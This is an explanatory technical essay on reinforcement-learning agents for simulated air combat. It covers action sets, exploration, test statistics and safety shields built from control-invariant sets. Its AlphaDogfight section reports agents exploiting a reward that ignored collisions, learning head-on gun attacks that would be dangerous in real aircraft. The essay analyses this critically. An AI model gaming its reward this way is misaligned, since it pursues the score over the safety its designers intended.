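In beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, aircraft fire guided missiles at opponents the pilots cannot see. Decisions are slower than in a dogfight, so designers often give the agent only tactical commands. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents such an environment, built on the JSBSim flight model. At each decision, the agent picks one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes and one of 9 speed changes, and chooses whether to request a missile launch. That makes 15 × 15 × 9 × 2 = 4,050 possible actions per decision, and more than 16 million possible sequences over two decisions.

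The agent can command changes of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 metres in altitude and 80 metres per second in speed, in either direction. The options are evenly spaced around "no change", in steps of about 6.4 degrees for heading, about 11.4 metres for altitude and 20 metres per second for speed.

In the supplied scenarios, the agent chooses an action every 0.4 seconds. An inner-loop controller with aircraft-specific settings translates that action into aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands, while JSBSim advances the flight in steps of at most 0.02 seconds. The agent can request a missile launch, but the simulator chooses an available missile and an eligible target that the aircraft is tracking.

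Sun and Tan compare this action set with those of three earlier environments. *BVR Gym* (2024) is for exploring tactics in long-range combat. *Light Aircraft Game*, or LAG, covers mainly close-range fights, and Cao (2025) describes its tasks and rewards. Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro (2024) built *B-ACE*, a lighter long-range environment, on the Godot game engine.

| Environment | Flight commands | Missile launch |
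|---|---|---|
| BVR Gym | Heading, altitude and throttle, each on a continuous scale | Automatic |
| LAG | 3 altitude, 5 heading and 3 speed options | Agent decides, in missile tasks |
| B-ACE | Heading, flight level and load factor | Agent decides |
| BVR Sim | 15 heading, 15 altitude and 9 speed options | Agent decides when; simulator picks target and weapon |

LAG's three flight settings have three, five and three options, which makes 45 flight commands, or 90 when the agent also decides whether to fire. B-ACE is the only one of the four that lets the agent set a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which determines how tightly the aircraft can turn.

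LAG and BVR Sim also differ in how they carry out the agent's commands. BVR Sim uses a conventional controller. In LAG, as Cao describes it, a second learned policy, trained on a separate task to stabilise and manoeuvre the aircraft, moves the controls. A "climb" command from the higher-level agent is therefore only as dependable as a second neural network, and an engineer who wants to know how the aircraft will respond has to examine two learned policies.

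In BVR Gym, the agent has no launch command because the environment fires missiles automatically, and the agent cannot hold fire. Removing an action from the agent's set therefore does not stop the event from happening, and someone checking the safety of launches in BVR Gym would have to examine the launch rule instead of the policy.

### One policy in five aircraft

An advantage of tactical commands is that "turn 20 degrees right" means the same thing in any aircraft, provided that the inner-loop controller can carry it out. Sun and Tan tested this with two policies. One had trained only in the F-16 and the other in all five of the aircraft listed below. They froze both and flew them one against one against a fixed scripted opponent, for 960 episodes per aircraft and condition. In one condition each aircraft had a controller with settings for its own type, and in the other every aircraft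 had the F-16's settings. These are the percentages of episodes won:

| Policy and controller | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on F-16, own controller | 52.81 | 47.40 | 22.00 | 80.11 | 32.47 |
| Trained on F-16, F-16 controller | 53.13 | 24.90 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 26.04 |
| Trained on all five, own controller | 65.85 | 52.92 | 33.54 | 77.08 | 47.08 |
| Trained on all five, F-16 controller | 65.63 | 35.71 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 44.68 |

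The F-16-trained policy won 80.11 per cent of its fights in the F-22 with the F-22's controller and none with the F-16's. In the F/A-18, the same switch to the F-16's controller cut its win rate from 22.00 to 1.88 per cent. The policy and its 4,050 possible commands stayed the same, so the change of controller caused the drop. Training on all five aircraft did not make up for the wrong controller, as the resulting policy won only 0.34 per cent of its fights in the F-22 with F-16 settings.

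The win rate of 80.11 per cent is much higher than the policy's win rate in the aircraft it trained on. The F-22 itself probably accounts for part of the difference, since a rule-based pilot that Sun and Tan also tested won 44.31 per cent of its fights in the F-22 and 31.88 per cent in the F-16. The table counts only wins and does not separate crashes from draws and shoot-downs, so it does not show whether the F-22 with the wrong controller crashed or flew safely but fought badly.

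Sun and Tan caution that only aggregate results survive from this older experiment. They therefore offer it as evidence about the controllers, not as a comparison of learning algorithms, which would need several independent training runs. The loss of the individual records matters because some of the numbers don't quite fit the description. The 22.00 per cent win rate reported for the F/A-18 doesn't match any whole number of wins in 960 episodes, since 211 wins would give 21.98 per cent and 212 would give 22.08. Rounding or a different number of episodes might explain the discrepancy, which is tiny compared with the effect of changing the controller.

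For a safety argument, the result means that an action set doesn't by itself determine how the aircraft will move. A 45-degree limit on heading changes applies to the agent's commands, but the aircraft's response depends on the controller. An engineer who verified the action set with one controller would have to verify it again with another.

### Why small commands can add up to a crash

BVR Sim's altitude command is a good test of the premise that allowed actions cannot combine into harm. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the aircraft completes each change of altitude before the next decision. If h(t) is its height in metres after t decisions, then

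h(t + 1) = h(t) + Δh(t), where −80 ≤ Δh(t) ≤ 80

A command to descend 80 metres is harmless at an altitude of 2,000 metres but would crash the aircraft at 60 metres. If an aircraft starts at 2,000 metres and repeats the same command every 0.4 seconds, the twenty-fifth descent flies it into the ground, ten seconds after the sequence began.

A real aircraft would take longer to descend, because losing 80 metres in 0.4 seconds means descending at 200 metres per second from the start. But if the controller measures each change from the aircraft's current height, repeating the command keeps the target 80 metres below the aircraft, so it never levels off. The aircraft's inertia delays the crash but also makes the descent harder to stop near the ground, since an aircraft already descending fast needs more than 60 metres to pull out.

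The step limit keeps the aircraft off the ground only for a limited time. In the simple model, the aircraft cannot be lower than h(0) − 80k metres after k decisions, so no policy can hit the ground from 2,000 metres in fewer than 25 decisions. Five minutes of flight contain 750 decisions, so the same guarantee would require starting above 60,000 metres, far higher than any fighter can fly. An action set rules out an outcome only when no permitted sequence of commands leads to it from the starting state, and a limit on the size of each step almost never rules out hitting the ground.

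The same applies to speed. From 200 metres per second, two reductions of 80 leave a target speed of 40, which is too slow for an F-16 to stay in the air. A missile launch can do harm with a single command, depending on what the missile is aimed at. In BVR Sim the simulator's logic selects the target, so the agent can launch at a bad moment, but a launch at the wrong aircraft would be an error in the selection logic.

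Designers can close some of these routes by changing the form of the command. If the agent chose an absolute altitude from a list that started at 1,000 metres, the target would never drop below 1,000, however often the agent repeated its lowest choice. The aircraft itself might still drop below that height if the inner-loop controller overshot at the end of a steep descent. The floor also wouldn't prevent a collision with a 2,000-metre mountain, because it is measured from sea level.

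Collisions with other aircraft or obstacles are harder to rule out by fixing the action set in advance. A heading that is safe now may lead to a collision in five seconds if another aircraft turns across it, and a fixed list of headings does not change with the other aircraft's position. Accounting for that position would require checking the current state before each command, which is what a shield or run time assurance system does.

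The designers of these environments did not rely on their action sets for safety. Cao reports that LAG penalises flying too low and flying too slowly at low altitude, and deducts a further 200 points for a crash, even though the higher-level agent sets only a direction, an altitude and a speed. Sun and Tan include altitude safety among the terms a researcher can put in the reward. Zhang and colleagues bounded their quadrotor's attitude commands and rewarded it for keeping clear of obstacles. They still added a filter that corrects its commands in flight, because they regarded a reward as an incentive and not a hard constraint. The quadrotor flew through forest at up to 7.5 metres per second, where it could hit a tree while holding an ordinary attitude.

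### What a coarser action set costs

A coarser action set makes learning easier because the agent does not have to learn to keep the aircraft level before it can learn tactics. It also limits what the aircraft can do. Pope and colleagues argue that high-level commands limit an agent's expressiveness and possibly its effectiveness, but they did not run the same agent with and without them.

How much these coarse steps matter depends on the task. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent scored by holding the opponent inside a cone 2 degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. The smallest turn that BVR Sim's agent can request is about 6.4 degrees, more than three times the width of that cone. It could aim a gun only by requesting a turn and cancelling it partway through, with one chance to cancel every 0.4 seconds. The same steps may be fine enough for launching a guided missile,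 which steers itself towards the target.

An agent that can only choose among trained policies loses performance in situations that none of them handles well. When one opponent kept forcing Lockheed Martin's agent through the hard deck, Pope and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. Their sixth version, which chose between two policies, finished its 300 test fights with 95 more wins than losses. The seventh chose among three and finished with 111 more wins than losses. They also changed the selector's reward between the two versions, so the extra policy may not account for all of the gain.

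Cao's results in LAG point the other way. In unarmed fights between teams of two, an agent trained with a multi-agent variant of PPO reached an average reward of 31.61 after 1.5 million steps with the hierarchy, and −66.92 without it. With a variant of SAC, the scores after 610,000 steps were 30.20 with the hierarchy and 7.82 without it. This suggests that the easier learning problem can outweigh the lost freedom, at least early in training. However, the evidence is poor. Cao gives a single score for each case and no measure of variation between runs. Cao also writes that the PPO variant's score with the hierarchy stayed negative throughout, which contradicts the 31.61 in the table.

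A coarse action set can also reduce safety, as the mild stick forces did in the 1997 dive recoveries. An agent that commands only heading, altitude and speed cannot directly command a harder pull. It can command an altitude 80 metres higher, but the inner-loop controller determines how much g the aircraft uses to reach it. If engineers tuned that controller for smooth cruising, the aircraft may hit the ground without using all its available lift. B-ACE's load-factor command lets the agent set the g directly, so the agent can also pull too hard or not hard enough.

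## How the learner explores, and how much it covers

The action set determines what an agent can do, but the agent learns only from the commands it tries. Training algorithms add randomness to the agent's commands, and designers vary the situations it faces, so that it tries more than the commands it would otherwise choose.

### Randomness in the commands

When the agent picks from a list of actions, the simplest way to explore is to choose at random with a small probability, ε, and take the best-rated action the rest of the time. BVR Sim's agent has 4,050 possible actions and makes 750 decisions in a five-minute flight. With ε at 0.05, it would act at random about 38 times per flight and choose any given action at random about once every 108 flights.

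Stick and throttle positions vary continuously, so algorithms usually explore by adding noise to the policy's commands. If the policy's output is 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns it into a value between 0.30 and 0.50 about two-thirds of the time. Noise drawn independently for each command largely cancels out, because an aircraft responds too slowly to follow a stick that jitters 50 times a second. Some algorithms therefore use noise that drifts slowly, which holds the stick to one side long enough to change the flight path.

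Lockheed Martin's team trained its air-combat agent with SAC, which explores through its entropy bonus. As Pope and colleagues set it out, the algorithm maximises the sum over all steps of

r + α · H

where r is the reward, H is the entropy of the policy's choice and α sets how much that entropy is worth. For two commands, H is 0.69 if the policy picks each half the time, 0.33 if it splits them 90 to 10, and zero if it always picks the same one. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent has one decision to make. If the two commands are worth the same, an even split scores best. If one is worth 1.1 points more, the best split is 90 to 10, and if it is worth 5 points more, the agent should pick the other about once in 22,000 decisions. The agent therefore explores most among commands that look about equally good, and hardly ever tries one that looks bad.

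### Variety in the starting states and opponents

Random commands seldom bring two simulated fighters into a firing position, so an agent that always started far from its opponent might never be rewarded for shooting. To avoid this, Pope and colleagues started half of the positional policy's episodes with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone and the other half at random. They started every episode for the two shooting policies with one aircraft in the other's gun zone. Some of those fights ended after a single step, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to collect more experience of shooting and being shot at.

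Training also varied the opponents, starting with easy scripted ones and adding harder ones once the agent was winning more than half of its fights. Eventually it faced 30 different opponents as well as itself, and fought more often against those that often beat it. Each opponent's share of the fights had to stay between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent, so the agent kept some practice against opponents it had already mastered. Some opponents imitated other competitors' agents, but only as far as the team had seen or guessed their behaviour. DeMay and colleagues ranked the agents in their own store with Elo, the chess rating system.

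### Ten decisions, 10³⁶ sequences

However the designers mix these methods, the agent tries only some of the possible command sequences. At one decision every 0.4 seconds, it makes ten decisions in four seconds of flight. With 4,050 actions to choose from each time, that allows 4,050¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10³⁶, sequences from a single starting state, not counting the opponent's possible actions.

Sun and Tan measured about 261 decisions per second in one-against-one fights on the faster version of their simulator. At that speed, a million copies running in parallel would need about 10²¹ years to try every sequence once, roughly a hundred billion times the age of the universe.

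In Sun and Tan's two-against-two fights, average reward nevertheless rose over about 22.5 million steps with each of two algorithms. Those steps divide into only 2.25 million ten-step sequences per aircraft. Sun and Tan ran each algorithm only once and treat the runs as a check that the software works, but the runs still show that learning doesn't need anything close to full coverage.

One reason is that many sequences lead to almost the same flight. Turning 6 degrees and then 13 puts the aircraft close to where turning 13 and then 6 would. Also, the network in the PPO program supplied with BVR Sim has separate outputs for heading, altitude, speed and firing, which come to 15 + 15 + 9 + 2 = 41 options, instead of a separate rating for each of the 4,050 combinations. What it learns about climbing in one combination therefore carries over to others.

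The learner generalizes between states because its neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. An agent that has learned to turn away from a missile 20 kilometres behind it will probably do the same at 21 kilometres, even if it never practised at that distance.

The reward narrows the search further. The learner continually updates its estimates of how much reward each command will lead to, so it can evaluate a command without trying every possible continuation. It mostly tries variations of what has worked so far.

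### Why a dangerous sequence can stay unseen

The same shortcuts leave gaps in coverage. Reward guidance steers the agent away from options that look bad, so it collects little further evidence about them or how to recover from them. Generalization fills the gaps with guesses, which are least reliable where a small change in the state has a large effect. For example, practising BVR Sim's 80-metre descents at high altitude does not teach a network to avoid them near the ground.

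Random exploration also rarely produces sustained manoeuvres. If an untrained agent in BVR Sim picks each of its 15 altitude options with equal probability, it will request the steepest descent ten times in a row about once in 577 billion attempts. The chance of such a run occurring even once in a million five-minute flights is about one in 800. The agent might still hit the ground by drifting downwards, but it would learn almost nothing about a steep, continuous dive.

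A frozen policy can easily produce the same dive. If the network wrongly rates the steepest descent as the best action, and its inputs are much the same 0.4 seconds later, it will issue that command again. Ten repetitions take four seconds. The chance that exploration produced a sequence during training is therefore weak evidence of how likely the finished policy is to produce it in flight.

### What a clean test record proves

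Since nobody can try every sequence, developers freeze the policy and test it on a sample of episodes. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A million episodes without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. A policy with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. The result is consistent with a true rate of zero or of 2 in a million.

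The last column of this table shows how long one copy of BVR Sim takes to simulate five-minute episodes. Sun and Tan measured the simulator running at about 104 times real time.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 33 days |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 2.7 years |

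The risk in the last row is classed as negligible in the US Air Force test guidance cited by Search. Even that test would be practical in simulation if many copies ran at once. In a real aircraft, a million five-minute flights would take more than 83,000 hours.

Training episodes don't count towards n, because the policy changes throughout training. If the algorithm updates the policy after every thousand episodes, a million clean training episodes test a thousand different policies for a thousand episodes each, and the final policy may not have flown in any of them. Training also includes random exploration, so even in the later episodes the aircraft behaves differently from how it would under the frozen policy, which is usually set to issue its top-rated command every time.

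Lockheed Martin's test results show why each policy needs its own record. The version of its agent that competed never broke the minimum altitude in testing, but the version from one day of training earlier broke it in 3 of 300 test fights. Between two later versions, breaches rose from none to three after an extra day of training. These counts are so small that chance could explain both changes, so the competing version's clean record is weak evidence that it was safer than the one before it.

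Pope and colleagues' 300 fights used only 50 starting scenarios, each flown from both sides against three opponents, so they covered less than 300 independent fights would. The 3/n formula assumes that testers draw every episode independently from the mix of situations they care about. Flying more fights from the same 50 scenarios would reveal little about fights that start differently.

An enemy makes this problem worse. A manoeuvre that makes the policy dive at the ground might come up once in ten million test episodes. An enemy pilot who discovers that it works will use it every time, so its frequency in testing does not measure the risk.

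### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials are the best-known case of agents finding tactics that their human opponents were not used to. DARPA chose eight teams, including Lockheed Martin and some much smaller companies. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams had less than a year to develop agents for simulated one-on-one dogfights between F-16s.

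The final ran over three days in August 2020. The agents fought the organisers' agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the top four went on to a knockout tournament. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company that had trained its agent by reinforcement learning, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course who flew wearing a virtual-reality headset.

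Five wins are a small sample. By the same reasoning as for clean test runs, they rule out only a true win rate below about 55 per cent, and only against one pilot, in that simulator and under those rules. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" (Fortune, 2020). Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told FedScoop that the test was "totally AI theater".

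The simulator gave each agent the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health without sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) points out that this never happens in real combat. DeMay and colleagues designed Banger's display to match the agent's information, with symbols for the opponent's range, heading and closing speed, but he still had to read them and react.

Exact data mattered because the 2-degree gun zone was narrow. An opponent 3,000 feet away had to be within about 52 feet of the line along the aircraft's nose, and one at 500 feet within about 9 feet. An error of a few dozen feet in the opponent's position would have spoiled many of those shots.

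The other caveat is that Heron's success came from aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front, according to DeMay and colleagues. They describe its wins over Banger as quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters pass each other. Banger flew tactics like those taught to F-16 pilots. He survived the first passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight.

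Damage per second in the simulation was (3,000 − d)/2,500 at a distance of d feet, falling from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000. The formula was the same for every direction of attack, so frontal attacks were rewarded as much as any others. Pope and colleagues' account of the rules lists no penalty for a collision or a near miss.

In real aircraft, a frontal attack is extremely dangerous. If two fighters fly toward each other, each at 400 knots, the distance between them shrinks by about 1,350 feet per second. They would cross the gun zone in under two seconds, and at its near edge they would be less than 0.4 seconds from colliding.

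The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020) forbade such attacks in training, requiring attackers to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect within 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is directly in front. The Trials' gun zone lay entirely within that distance. The instruction also required at least 500 feet between fighters in ordinary training and allowed unrestricted manoeuvring only above 5,000 feet. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) has since replaced *AFI11-214*.

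Heron's agent broke no rules of its training environment, because the designers had not included the rules that human pilots follow in training. Exploration finds whatever behavior the environment permits and rewards. Lockheed Martin's agent, which beat an Air Force weapons instructor five fights to none, also took frontal shots because the reward for its shooting policies ignored which way the opponent was facing.

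Lockheed Martin's loss to Heron probably shows the same effect. In most of the final's fights, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first head-on exchange. Pope and colleagues noticed that it tended to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. They suspect that training with ten times the health had taught it to wait. An aircraft with that much health could usually expect another pass, but in the competition it often did not get one.

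A good defence of what the agents did is that the exercise was meant to find out what software could do in a dogfight, and an agent limited to approved manoeuvres could only rediscover them. In The War Zone, the commander of a Navy F/A-18 squadron urged aviators to study the advantages an AI pilot would have rather than dwell on the contest's artificial rules. The ban on frontal gun attacks is also a training rule that protects pilots in peacetime, and it doesn't prove that the attacks would fail in war.

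A new tactic counts as a discovery if the conditions it relies on also hold for real aircraft. The frontal attack relied on perfect data and on there being no listed penalty for collisions, and neither condition holds for real aircraft. Heron and Lockheed Martin both arrived at the tactic, but this adds little evidence that it is a discovery, since both trained under the same rules. A better test would be to retrain with sensor errors and a heavy penalty for collisions, and see whether the agent still learns the tactic.

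Designers who don't want an agent to use a tactic have to change its training environment. They could give no credit for damage from more than 135 degrees of aspect, but an attack from 134 degrees would still count, so the agent would still be rewarded for finding it. Shield AI reports that when DARPA's later programme put agents in a real jet, pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for gunshots. They suggested a limit on closing speed that depended on the distance to the target, and engineers built it into the training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

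## Safe states, recoverable states and shields

Pilots suggested limiting the closing speed of Shield AI's agent according to its distance from the target. A rule for blocking dangerous commands likewise has to depend on the aircraft's state, and it has to act early, because by the time the danger is obvious there may be no command left that avoids it.

### Admissible and control-invariant states

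Engineers write safety rules as constraints on the state, such as a minimum height or a maximum load factor. Each constraint is a function φ that is zero or positive when the aircraft obeys the rule. The *admissible set*, as Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, define it, contains every state that breaks none of the M rules:

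A = { s : φ₁(s) ≥ 0, φ₂(s) ≥ 0, …, φ_M(s) ≥ 0 }

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller cannot stay safe just by avoiding failure at each step, because some admissible states lead to failure later whatever the controller does.

A *control-invariant set* leaves those states out. It is a part C of the admissible set from which the aircraft never has to leave. If f(s, u) is the state that follows when the aircraft takes action u in state s, the condition is:

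for every s in C, there is an available action u such that f(s, u) is also in C

Because the next state is in C too, it also has an action that leads to a state in C, so the system can stay in C indefinitely. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives the continuous-time version, in which some control signal must keep the whole future trajectory inside C. The largest control-invariant set within the admissible set is the *viability kernel*. Massiani and colleagues note that a system that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time.

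Some papers give a weaker condition. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, define their control-invariant set by requiring only that some action lead to a state in A. This guarantees just one more safe step, so a filter built from the definition would act too late. The methods they test are stricter. One predicts where a backup controller would take the system and requires every state along the way to be admissible.

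### One dive

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second and can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 39.2 m/s². That is four times gravity, so the wings have to produce lift of about five times the aircraft's weight. The height it loses before it levels off is

v² / (2a) = 150² / (2 × 39.2) = 287 metres

If half a second passes before the pull takes effect, the aircraft loses another 75 metres, for a total of 362. A real aircraft would need more height, because lift builds gradually and acts at right angles to the flight path, so in a steep dive only part of it points upwards.

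The admissible set for this dive is every height above zero. The control-invariant set is every combination of height and descent rate that leaves room to recover, and the room needed grows with the square of the descent rate:

| Descent rate | Height needed at 39.2 m/s² | With a half-second delay | Height needed at 29.4 m/s², no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 32 m | 57 m | 43 m |
| 100 m/s | 128 m | 178 m | 170 m |
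| 150 m/s | 287 m | 362 m | 383 m |
| 200 m/s | 510 m | 610 m | 680 m |

When the aircraft is at 200 metres and descending at 150 metres per second, it is still within the altitude limit but can no longer avoid a crash. Even if it pulls up as hard as it can, it hits the ground 1.7 seconds later, still descending at 83 metres per second.

The weaker condition does not detect this. If the controller makes a decision every half second and always pulls, the aircraft descends from 200 metres through about 130, 70 and 19 metres before it hits the ground. The weaker condition counts the states at 200, 130 and 70 metres as safe because the next state is still above ground. It first fails at 19 metres, about a fifth of a second before impact.

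### How a shield is built

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the shield from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software, and adapted it to reinforcement learning. A shield works out which actions are safe in the current state and offers the agent only those. (They also use the word for a filter that corrects an action after the agent has chosen it, which is a form of run time assurance.)

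The designers start with a model of how the system moves. This model can be much coarser than the training simulator. For the dive, height and descent rate are enough.

Software then computes the control-invariant set, commonly by starting with every admissible state and removing those from which every action leads outside the set. Some of the remaining states could stay in the set only by moving to states just removed, so the software repeats the process until a pass removes nothing. For an aircraft descending at 150 metres per second, with a decision every half second, the first pass removes states below 70 metres. This limit rises to 130 metres on the second pass, 181 on the third and 222 on the fourth, which removes the state of the aircraft at 200 metres. It settles at 286 metres after eight passes, slightly below the exact limit of 287, because the lowest point of the pull-out falls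 between two decisions. The weaker condition is equivalent to stopping after the first pass.

The third step is the mask. In each state, the shield predicts the result of every action and removes those that lead outside the set. Suppose that the agent, still descending at 150 metres per second, can steepen the dive by 9.8 m/s², hold its descent rate, or pull up at 39.2 m/s²:

| Height | Steepen | Hold | Pull up |
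|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 370 m | Removed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 340 m | Removed | Removed | Allowed |
| 200 m | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The agent explores only the actions that remain. If a policy at 370 metres would steepen with probability 0.5, hold with 0.3 and pull up with 0.2, the software sets the first probability to zero and scales the others up to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can still try any action at 400 metres, and it never crashes while it learns. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in a system without randomness, a large enough penalty also makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can. But that result applies to the controller at the end of learning, and the agent may crash many times before then.

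The agent never tries masked actions during training, so it doesn't learn how bad they are. The frozen policy therefore needs the same mask in flight. Removing the mask after training would mean flying an untested policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the set by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model, and the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The states from which it can win, whatever the environment does, form the "winning region", which is a control-invariant set.

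The worked example is a 100-litre water tank. With the valve open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. A level of 95 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve there could make an overflow unavoidable. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

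The researchers tested shields in simulation on two grid worlds, a car driving around a block, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every setting and usually learned faster, perhaps because they spent no time on disasters. These results are encouraging, but the problems were small. The researchers had an exact model of the grid worlds, and software computed the shields for them in two seconds or less.

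### A shield for hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the method to a simulated vehicle cruising at 2,500 metres per second at an altitude of 35 kilometres. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The agent chooses among 20 actions, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. The shield enforces limits on air pressure, load factor, heating and Mach number.

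Rastgoftar's definition correctly requires the next state to lie within the safe set itself. To compute the set, the software divides the states into about 10,000 cells and removes cells until each remaining cell has at least one action leading to another remaining cell. The agent then learns a table of action values, and the shield's mask applies both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates the table. Otherwise, the agent would overrate a state because of an action with a high estimated value that the shield blocks there.

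Rastgoftar presents a simulated test flight in which the vehicle starts with its flight-path angle outside the desired range, returns to cruise and breaks none of the hard limits. The flight shows that the program works, but it is little evidence of how often the vehicle would break a limit, because it is a single run simulated with the same equations that the shield uses.

A cell can also be marked safe when some states in it are not, because the software tests each action from only one representative state per cell. Suppose a cell in the dive example covered heights from 200 to 400 metres, with 300 as the representative. The software would keep the cell because an aircraft at 300 metres can recover, but an aircraft at 220 metres would crash. The invariance that Rastgoftar claims therefore holds for the table of cells but not necessarily for the vehicle's continuous motion. The training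 procedure includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee were exact. Testing the worst state in each cell would fix the problem with representative states but make the safe set smaller.

### What the guarantee assumes

If an aircraft starts in a control-invariant set and the shield allows only actions that keep it there, the aircraft never breaks a constraint. This holds for any policy, even an untrained one, and throughout exploration, so it would also cover learning in flight. But the proof is about a model, and it applies to a real aircraft only under four conditions.

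The model has to be correct, or at least wrong only in the safe direction. If the aircraft in the dive weighs a quarter more than the model assumes and its wings produce the same lift, its net upward acceleration is 29.4 m/s² instead of 39.2. It then needs 383 metres to recover, but the shield still treats it as safe down to 287 metres. At that height the shield allows only the hardest pull, as designed, and the aircraft hits the ground at 75 metres per second.

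Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition explicitly. They prove that the system can break a rule only after the environment has done something that the model ruled out. Their construction also counts every state after such an event as a win for the controller, because the shield is only meant to work when the model holds. In practice, the shield stops blocking actions once it detects that its model is wrong, so an aircraft would need a separate backup for that case. A model can also be uncertain without anyone noticing. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) criticises earlier methods for judging safety by the best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring how uncertain that estimate was.

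The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Hamilton and colleagues assume that the observation contains the full state. If the aircraft in the dive is descending at 160 metres per second when its instruments show 150, it needs 327 metres rather than 287. An error in height matters just as directly. In Search's mission environment, where the aircraft flew into missile zones that had moved, a shield using the same outdated map would have allowed the same headings.

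Disturbances such as gusts need a known limit. The condition for invariance then becomes stricter, because one action has to work for every disturbance w that the designers consider possible:

for every s in C, there is an action u such that f(s, u, w) is in C for every w in W

If gusts can accelerate the aircraft downward at up to 4.9 m/s², the dive needs 328 metres. The proof does not cover real gusts that W leaves out, but including gusts that never happen makes the shield block manoeuvres that would have been safe.

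Finally, it must be feasible to compute the set, and the work grows very quickly with the number of quantities in the state. Ten intervals for each of Rastgoftar's four quantities make 10⁴ cells. The F-16 model in Tunnel has 13 equations, and ten intervals for each of its 13 quantities make 10¹³ cells. At a million cells per second, one pass over them would take 116 days, and the method needs many passes. Adding an opponent with the same model brings the total to 10²⁶ cells. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* reports that imposing safety on exploration is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

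A shield can work from a simplified model instead of the whole state. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the amount of computation depends on the size of this model, however complicated the rest of the system is. The dive example needed only two numbers, height and descent rate. However, the model has to make cautious assumptions about everything it omits. With only height and descent rate, it has to assume an upward acceleration that the aircraft can reach at every speed, weight and bank angle at which the shield might be used.

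Another method is to describe the set of recoverable states by a simple shape instead of listing its cells. A zonotope is a many-sided generalisation of a box that a computer can store as a centre and a short list of directions. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) finds zonotopes that fit inside the true set, so every state in them has a control sequence that keeps the system within its constraints for a chosen period.

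It also matters whether the computation shrinks or grows the set of states. If software that removes bad states runs out of time, some lost states remain in its set. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes a sequence of growing sets and shows that each one is already control-invariant. Engineers can therefore stop the computation at any point and use the current set, but the shield will then block some safe actions.

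### When the shield is too cautious

Suppose engineers allow for an aircraft a quarter heavier than planned, gusts of 4.9 m/s², a 10 m/s error in the measured descent rate and a half-second delay. Each margin is reasonable, but together they raise the height needed in the dive from 287 to about 602 metres. An agent behind that shield would learn almost nothing about fast descents at low altitude, and a pilot who could recover safely from 400 metres would find it a nuisance.

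Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tried to restrict the drone less by measuring disturbances instead of assuming the worst. They flew a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, through a model canyon that narrowed along the route. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone around, more strongly towards the narrow end. A simple statistical model used data from the latest part of the flight to estimate the likely strength of the next disturbances. The software then used zonotopes to predict where a command could take the drone.

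A command passed if none of the predicted positions touched an obstacle and the drone could return from each of them to its current position. The second condition serves the same purpose as an invariant set, because a drone that is safe at take-off and can always go back never enters a state it cannot leave. When a command failed, a conventional controller took over for that step, so the mechanism corrected choices rather than masking them.

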